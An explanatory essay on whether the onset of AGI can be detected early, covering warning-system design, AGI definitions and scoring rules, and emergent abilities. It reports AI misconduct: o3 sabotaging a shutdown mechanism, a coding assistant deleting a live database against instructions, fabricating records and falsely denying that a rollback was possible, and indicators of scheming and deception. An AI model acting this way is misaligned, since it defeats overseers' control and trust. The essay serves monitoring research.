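# Can AI Systems Give Early Warning of Their Own General Intelligence? Detection, False Alarms and Response

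## What an early warning of general intelligence would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level across many domains. Definitions differ on how broad that work must be, how well the system must do it and how independently it must work. The onset of AGI is the point or period when a system first meets a stated definition. An early warning would be a signal that onset is near, sent to someone who can still respond usefully.

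The signal might come from the AI system itself. Its output might state that it can now do things it could not do a month earlier, or instruments that read its internals might detect an unreported change. In either case, detecting the signal would be only one part of a warning system, and the other parts can fail too.

### The parts of a warning system

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines an *early warning system* for hazards such as floods and cyclones as having four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication from an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one element fails, the whole system could fail. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses the same four elements and counts a system as effective only when people act on its warnings.

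For AGI, it helps to divide a warning more finely, into an event, a sensor, a threshold, a recipient, a response and enough lead time for that response. A household smoke detector illustrates all six. The event is a fire large enough to trap people in the house. The sensor responds to particles in the air, and the threshold is the particle density at which the manufacturer has set the siren to sound. The recipients are the people asleep upstairs, and their response is to leave. The lead time is the interval between the siren sounding and the stairs becoming impassable.

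If a smoke detector sounds and a dangerous fire follows, the warning counts as a hit. A dangerous fire without a warning is a miss, and a warning over burnt toast is a false alarm. Even a hit can come too late to be useful. If the detector sounds two minutes before smoke fills the stairs, a family that needs three minutes to wake, find the children and get out will be trapped. Lead time has to exceed the total time people need to notice, decide and act.

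A working sensor can also fail to give warning if nobody knows which readings are dangerous. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of OceanGate, which took paying passengers down to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its carbon-fibre submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them when critics questioned the hull's safety. Its director of marine operations objected in January 2018 that a hull could fail within milliseconds, so monitoring alone would not be enough. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in hull strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated the reading as an emergency. The company made several more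 deep dives, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in OceanGate's position, with plenty of measurements and no theory for deciding which ones matter. They chose the case to make that point, and one submersible can't show how often monitoring fails. But the case does show two problems that are easy to confuse, a lack of knowledge and a lack of lead time. OceanGate had no threshold for its measurements, which better engineering might have supplied. A reading taken at the moment of failure could not have helped, because it would have left only milliseconds to act.

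### Forecasts, evaluations and shutdown rules

Seismologists distinguish strictly between warnings and forecasts. The US Geological Survey reserves "early warning" for a notice sent after an earthquake has started (*What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities and prediction*). Forecasts and probabilities resemble those for weather and climate. A prediction would give an earthquake's time, place and size, which nobody can yet do. According to PreventionWeb, early warning works because seismometers detect the beginning of the rupture and data travels much faster than the damaging waves, which gives people from a few seconds to more than a minute of warning.

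A forecast, such as an estimate that AGI has even odds of arriving by some year, covers a period and need not concern any particular system. A warning calls for action based on a current observation of an existing system. The earthquake case also shows that a warning can be useful after the event has begun, as long as it reaches people before the harm does. A laboratory that recognised AGI a day after onset, before anyone had released or copied the model, might still have time to act before the consequences arrived. The value of such a late warning depends on how quickly the consequences follow.

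An active evaluation, in which people set a system tasks to find out what it can do, is like a fire inspection. The result may well trigger an alarm, but it describes only what the system did that day, with the tools and time the testers allowed, and nobody is checking between evaluations. Passive monitoring, in which people read a system's internals or work logs without setting it a test, is closer to a smoke detector because it can run continuously.

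An automatic shutdown rule, such as a standing instruction to halt training when a reading passes a fixed value, acts without first warning anyone. This saves the minutes or weeks that people would spend deciding, but it also means that every false alarm sets off the full response, because nobody can check first whether the alarm is real.

### Where the sensor could sit

Outsiders could examine the model's internals without its cooperation. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a property in a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), or compare checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. But they have to know which pattern to look for, and nobody has a confirmed example of AGI on which to train the probe.

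The model could report on itself. Asking it takes almost no effort, and it answers in plain language, but this works only if the model has accurate information about its own abilities and reports it honestly. If either condition fails, the model may give the same reassuring answer. This worry dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. As Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) note in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

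People could also look at records of the work a model does, such as how much of a laboratory's code it writes, which experiments it runs, and how often a person has to step in. These records are appealing because they cover things that actually happened. But they lag behind the model's abilities, since an ability doesn't appear in them until someone has used it.

### The argument that AGI has no fire alarm

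Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that no sign of approaching AGI would do what people expect of a fire alarm. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, quotes his central argument in a long reply (2021).

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in questionnaires in a room and then let smoke in. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. He thinks nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. He pointed out that people walk out when a fire alarm rings, even though most alarms turn out to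 be nothing and a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He argues that the alarm creates common knowledge that it is now acceptable to leave, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.

A fire alarm for AGI would have to be a sign that people could act on without fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky gave several reasons not to expect one. Inventors themselves misjudge how close they are. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew, and Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Not knowing how to do something feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. The date also depends on what the leading project knows, while most observers have only average knowledge of the field.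 And people can dispute any milestone short of AGI, because the impressive tasks that machines manage early tend to turn out to have simple solutions. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned at least as much about chess as about progress towards general intelligence.

The claim that observers will stay equally unsure until nearly the end can be expressed mathematically. If AGI arrives with probability *p* = 1/20 every year, whatever anyone has seen, the expected wait is always 1/*p*, or twenty years, even on the eve of arrival. Observers in that world can reason correctly and still have no warning, because there is no sign to detect. A sign is useful only to the extent that onset is more likely soon after it than without it. Yudkowsky did not prove that no such sign exists. His firmer claim is that people would not agree on one. His test therefore depends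 on people's agreement rather than the sign's accuracy, so a perfect probe would fail if eminent researchers disputed its reading, and a poor indicator would pass if everybody had agreed to act on it.

Grace doubts that real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people seated among actors still stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do. Her examples are videos, news stories and tweets, so they show that people sometimes don't respond to alarms, but not how often. She expects concern about AI to grow as concern usually does, through accumulating evidence and argument, and through a few people willing to be embarrassed early. She is agnostic about whether a fire alarm for AGI will come, and considers the question much less important than Yudkowsky does.

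She also notes that Darley and Latané leaned towards a slightly different explanation, in which people take the calm of others as evidence that there is no danger. If people hold back mainly from embarrassment, a warning has to be public, and someone has to have declared in advance that reacting is fine. If they instead misread the danger, better evidence would help even if they received it in private.

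### Canaries and indicators

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes something more modest than an alarm. It describes a way to identify advances in AI that would give early warning of some transformative event, as canaries once warned miners of bad air. Researchers ask experts from several disciplines what stands between present systems and the event, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means at minimum that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or form a bottleneck with no way round.

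They tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as a system at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. The milestones came from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. One chain in the graph runs from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for things that cannot be observed, to reasoning about causes. Three candidate canaries emerged:

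- representations that keep the separate factors of an input apart, so that the system can recombine them;
- flexible memory, which can store, recognise and reuse knowledge;
- the ability to posit unobservables, such as another agent's intentions.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without the expert group their method calls for, and describe the map as far from definitive.

In "Artificial Canaries", Cremer and Whittlestone count an early warning as successful if it gives regulators and the people affected enough time to debate what is coming and steer it. They grant that this assumes a lag between the canary, their term for a warning sign, and the event, and that some canaries might unlock later milestones very quickly. They favour a low bar for calling something a canary because they would rather spend a little too much on watching false positives than miss a large change.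 They say that only a record of the method's predictions could show how accurate it is.

Choosing underlying capacities over impressive feats partly answers Yudkowsky's point about chess, since a capacity that many others depend on is harder to dismiss as a trick. But somebody still has to decide whether a system has "flexible memory", and will probably do so by giving it a task, which it may be able to solve with a shortcut that doesn't require flexible memory.

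The other proposal adapts a military intelligence method called indications and warning, which US analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, force deployments and build-ups of equipment. In 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applied it to loss of control, in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. An *indicator* is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it is happening. The team lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of an objective nobody intended) and drift in the model's behaviour over time. Warning levels run from 0,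 with no indications anywhere, to 5, where controls have failed and harm is occurring at scale. At level 1, there are indications only in research settings.

They cite Palisade Research's experiments, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, as a sign of self-preservation. They also describe a case outside the laboratory in 2025, when an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that no rollback was possible.

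That last case shows how hard it is to fix a threshold. It fits Level 2 because it was an isolated incident in real use. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put it in their category of deception, self-preservation and scheming, and their signs of Level 4 include strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators converging in a single case. Two careful analysts could therefore place it two levels apart. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

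Success here means that people carry out a response they agreed and scripted beforehand, while the system can still be returned to a safe state. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because a prior agreement could supply some of the common knowledge that he expected no event to create. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the work says that no overnight incident with "blinking red lights" is expected, which is another reason to settle the levels early. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues exclude AGI from their scope, noting that scientists are still trying to agree on what it is, and most of their indicators track conduct rather than ability. Those indicators would miss a highly capable system that behaved well and flag a mediocre one that lied. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also caution that static tests must be supplemented by continuous monitoring after release, that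 loss of control may come by routes nobody foresaw, that systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond.

A reliable early warning of AGI therefore requires all five premises to hold. If, for illustration, each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

1. **A definable onset.** People can state beforehand what would count as the arrival of AGI. Otherwise nobody can score an alarm as a hit or a false one.
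2. **A prior trace.** Something that people can observe changes before onset, early enough to leave useful lead time.
3. **A trustworthy reading.** The sensor goes on measuring the same thing as the system grows more capable, even if the system can recognise that people are monitoring it.
4. **Tolerable false alarms.** They are rare enough, or cheap enough, that recipients keep responding.
5. **A timely response.** Someone with the authority to act receives the warning, believes it and acts within the lead time.

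## Which event the alarm should detect

People who say that AGI has already arrived and people who say it is decades away often argue from much the same evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) attributes this to different definitions of AGI. The paper tests one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. An alarm that sounded for those systems would therefore have been correct under the task-performance definitions and false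 under the three that the claim failed. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another scorer might disagree on details.

The choice of definition also changes the expected date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may be the time employers would need to adopt the machines, and part may come from the wording, since different framings of a single definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

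### The candidate triggers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes levels of AGI that compare a system with skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a system from 0% to 100% on tests like those psychologists use on people. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people tend to conflate: the capability first exists, then people deploy it widely, then it measurably changes society.

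| Candidate trigger | What it measures | Who could measure it | When the answer would come |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Performance against people in most economically valuable work | Employers and labour economists, from records of real work | Mostly after onset, because the evidence comes from use |
| Levels of AGI | Rank among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Developers or outside evaluators, once somebody builds the benchmark | Around onset, if they test often |
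| AGI score | Marks in ten cognitive domains | Anyone with access to the system | A rising score before onset, and 100% at onset |
| Capability exists | The first system with the ability | The developer, and outsiders only if it lets them in | At onset or soon after |
| Wide deployment | Use in common products and workflows | Developers, customers and market researchers | After onset |
| Social transformation | Productivity, employment, national security | Statistical agencies and governments | Possibly decades after onset |

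The charter's definition concerns work, so the best evidence for it would come from workplaces. Morris and colleagues object that this makes deployment part of the definition. Legal, ethical or social obstacles might keep a system out of a job long after it became able to do it, and an alarm that waited for economic results would be delayed by just as long. They add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. Prices could also change which work counts as economically valuable. If AI made bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping would stop being a large part of economically valuable work, and what remained would be mostly the work that AI still couldn't do.

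Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A system at their "Competent" level performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. For English writing, skilled adults are those who are literate and fluent in English. "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. In September 2023 they placed the leading language models at the bottom level, "Emerging", because the models were competent at only a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

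"Levels of AGI" also places other definitions on its scale. The claim that the models of 2023 were already AGI fits "Emerging", many older definitions fit "Competent", and the definition in OpenAI's charter best matches "Virtuoso". So an alarm based on one definition could go off three levels before an alarm based on another, even if both worked correctly.

Their framework can't yet be used as a trigger because they supply neither a benchmark nor a pass mark. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things. To show that a system is not AGI, a tester only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Concluding that a system is AGI takes longer, because testers must search widely and fail to find such tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a further objection from Atoosa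 Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the framework treats a system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, which would suit an alarm better because observers could see a system approaching the AGI threshold.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later paper from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), fills part of the gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults a system outperforms in each faculty. The median here is lower than in the levels of AGI, which compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. On a programming task, outperforming half of these adults is much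 easier than outperforming half of all programmers.

Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient for this job. They find large gaps in tests of metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a test for AGI that people can use now. It scores ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists have developed from more than a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10%, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5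 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which testers check by asking, for example, what happened in a film the user showed the system last weekend.

Such a score could give warning because it can climb for years before it reaches 100%, but it is hard to predict when it will get there. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, and a straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. However, both models scored zero for storing memories, so all the progress came from other domains, and the line can't be used to predict when that gap will close.

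The RAND stages affect how much lead time any of these definitions could offer. The capability will probably exist first inside the company that built the system, where outsiders can't see it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains two to four decades after they adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Nobody knows which case AGI would resemble, and very capable systems might speed up their own deployment.

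They recommend tying safety and security measures to the capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it, while policies on jobs and education can follow economic effects. This is a good reason for a safety alarm to detect the first stage, when the capability appears. For a labour ministry, that stage would be a warning of later economic effects, as an earthquake alert warns of shaking to come.

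### How the scoring rule can decide the verdict

Even people who accept the same tests can disagree about how to combine the results. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, and everyone has agreed to sound the alarm at 90.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Alarm at 90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 100 + 10) / 10 | 91 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) | about 79 | No |
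| Harmonic mean | 10 / (9/100 + 1/10) | about 53 | No |
| Minimum | lowest score | 10 | No |

The weights matter too. If the weak domain counts for 20% of the total instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean falls to 82 and that alarm does not go off either.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all these rules as members of one family, the generalised mean. For *n* domains with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

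M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* controls how much strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity.

Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5's scores in the ten domains and got 58 with the arithmetic mean, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive number. If the replacement had been one point out of 100, the geometric mean would have been nearly 40.

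Fourati proposes averaging the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. As support, Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18%. But the two scores measure different things, and their rough match may be a coincidence.

The rules all give the same result at a pass mark of 100, where Hendrycks and colleagues set their line for AGI, because no average can reach 100 unless every domain does. But an early warning has to sound below that line, where the choice of rule determines how early it comes. With nine domains already at 100, the arithmetic mean reaches 90 while the tenth domain is still at 0. The geometric mean reaches 90 when the tenth is at about 35, the harmonic mean at about 47, and the minimum only at 90. The alarms could sound years apart if the last domain improved slowly, but the three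 stricter ones would sound together if a new memory component raised it from 0 to 90 in a single release.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

This favours the stricter rules as a definition of AGI, but not necessarily as a warning of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around a missing ability, for instance by giving a model with no lasting memory a very long text to read each time. They consider these workarounds inefficient and brittle, but a system that relied on them could do a lot of good or harm while scoring close to zero under the minimum rule.

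### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A great deal of money depended on one definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the later wording and describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened.

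In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than general intelligence. But the reported test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so it would have required a sales forecast, which the two companies could have disputed. Profit is also a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. And a laboratory that built AGI but kept it off the market might never pass the test.

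In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified the declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process remained the same.

Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

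While the clause lasted, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change it. Judged by these questions, the expert panel was an improvement on the profit test because OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone. But the two companies could still change the arrangement by agreement, and within six months they did, settling on calendar dates, which are much harder to dispute.

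OpenAI gave predictability and simplicity as the reasons for the amendment, so the episode doesn't prove that the companies had found AGI impossible to define. One contract is limited evidence, but it suggests that when money depends on a trigger, the parties will push the definition towards something they can count, whether or not it tracks the event. A safety trigger would have a similar problem with the incentive reversed, because a developer that had to delay a release after a finding of AGI would lose money by reporting one. The people who certify the result should therefore have no stake in it, and no party with a stake should be able to change the test alone.

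### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might one day look back on this model as the point when AGI was created. The following Monday Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

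Brockman did cite Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, works out the goal and plans how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on launch day. Each came from a different harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory during a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. An alarm set at 90% would have gone off only with the adapter.

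The score from the standard harness allows fair comparisons between developers and over time. The score from the adapter comes closer to showing what the system can do when its developer sets it up well, which is what a safety alarm needs to measure. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people no longer use the model alone. They accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which is awkward because we wouldn't say a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

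The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. He recalled that the foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's reason is that closed, predictable puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

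Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark covers only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He said he would be astonished if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Morris and colleagues ask for this kind of counterexample, but Walsh predicted that one exists without giving it. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition or measurement is stable enough to support the claim. Her objection applies equally to the claim that Astra is not AGI.

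Other critics questioned the numbers. According to a Fortune report cited by Live Science, a draft announcement sent to news organisations gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, before 99.9% appeared on OpenAI's site. After the launch, OpenAI also changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspected that tests had been repeated under slightly different conditions to find the best result. The gap between 98.6% and 99.9% would matter for an alarm that had a sharp threshold and relied on the developer's own scoring, though it hardly matters for whether Astra is AGI.

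None of the candidate definitions clearly supports Brockman and Huang. The charter's definition depends on performance at work. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, ranked it well below its predecessor's earlier position on GDPval-AA, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. That ranking doesn't support the claim that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, though it can't settle the question because it compares models with one another and not with workers.

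Placing a system on the levels of AGI would require comparing it with skilled adults on most kinds of cognitive task. OpenAI reported a score of about 98% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems, but AGI Society notes that nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed components of general intelligence. An AGI score would also require results in all ten domains, including memory storage, where GPT-5 failed completely. Brockman and Huang were talking about the RAND stage at which the capability exists, which is the hardest stage for outsiders to check.

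Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra was used to formalise and verify it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not all Astra's. The announcement also matters for alarm design, because the world was debating Astra while OpenAI had a more capable model. An alarm that covers only released models may sound long after onset.

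By early October the dispute was still unresolved, and OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The company did not need a ruling on AGI to decide this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Whether there is a single event at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses their phrase for the possibility that AGI will have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slowly enough for societies to adapt. If that is right, the day a laboratory's system reaches the threshold for AGI is not very important, and people should watch how fast businesses and governments adopt the technology.

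Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also doubt that there will be a single great change, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think AI progress may continue to accelerate well beyond human level, in which case it might be better described as a series of transformations across science and technology than as one step when AGI appears. They don't forecast this, but they can't rule it out. If it happens, one alarm would not be enough, because it would sound at the first change and give no warning of the later ones.

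Some of the most dangerous abilities might also arrive separately from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after it, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure or do all AI research without people. Sarma and colleagues also say that dangerous capabilities could come before or after AGI, however it is defined, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie their safety measures to specific capabilities for this reason. Somebody who waited for AGI before taking precautions against engineered pathogens could act too late.

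These are good reasons to have other alarms as well, but weaker reasons to give up on an AGI line, because an arbitrary line can still be useful. A fixed voting age is arbitrary, but it lets officials run an election without examining every voter's judgement. People should choose the AGI line before they know which systems will cross it. After Astra's launch, an enthusiast could pick a definition that the model met and a sceptic could pick one that it failed, so neither had to admit a mistake.

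The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. When Huang made his claim, Marcus could answer by pointing to the list. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments also set explicit triggers, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, or the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. If either trigger were met, planners who had been counting on slow progress would have to revise their assumptions. That response is mild, so a trigger set slightly too high or too low would do little harm.

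Fixing a line in advance means fixing the score, the tasks, the human comparison group, the harness, the rule for combining scores and the certifying body. Changing any one of these can reverse the verdict. The tasks cause the most trouble, because a test that stays the same for years leaks into training data, and developers learn to aim at it. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, which seems to conflict with a fixed line. A line set as a percentile can stay fixed while the tasks change. If testers give every new task to people drawn from the same population, "better than the median adult" keeps roughly the same meaning even after they have replaced all the original questions.

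One could then define onset as the first time that any system inside a developer, released or not, beats the median of a stated human sample in all ten of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues list. The alarm might sound when a system does so in eight. People could later score such an alarm as a hit or a miss, which they can't do with Brockman's remark. They would have months to respond if the last two faculties improve gradually, but no time if both arrive in one training run.

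## Whether general intelligence would arrive with a detectable internal change

An alarm that sounds when a system has eight of ten required abilities gives useful warning if the last two develop slowly, or if something measurable changes inside the model before they appear. Either condition can hold without the other. An ability can appear suddenly in test results after the mechanisms behind it have been forming inside the model for weeks, and it can also improve steadily with no internal event to detect.

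### Abrupt abilities and the metric objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known evidence for abrupt arrival. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters.

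A model's failure at a task has been a poor guide to whether a larger model would also fail. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with 540 billion parameters, without the major design changes they had suggested.

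Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
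|---|---|
| 95% | about 0.6% |
| 99% | about 37% |
| 99.9% | about 90% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than five percentage points, but the chance of completing the task rises from almost zero to 90%. Quanta Magazine describes the same effect in addition problems, where larger models got more of the digits right.

If this explained every jump, developers could get early warning by tracking accuracy per step, which would rise while the share of completed tasks was still near zero. But they would have to know in advance which steps mattered. Real tasks also depart from the formula, because mistakes cluster and a system can sometimes correct them.

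But the metric doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues, who had already considered this explanation, also found jumps on classification tasks, where there is no long answer for small errors to spoil. On six tasks, they found that the model's loss, a continuous measure of how little probability it gives to the right answer, improved at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise.

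Later work replaced the all-or-nothing scores and still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at successive points in training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a continuous error score all improved only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were learning addition and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Even on a continuous measure of error, the models fell into separate clusters of those that had learned the skill and those that had not, with few in between.

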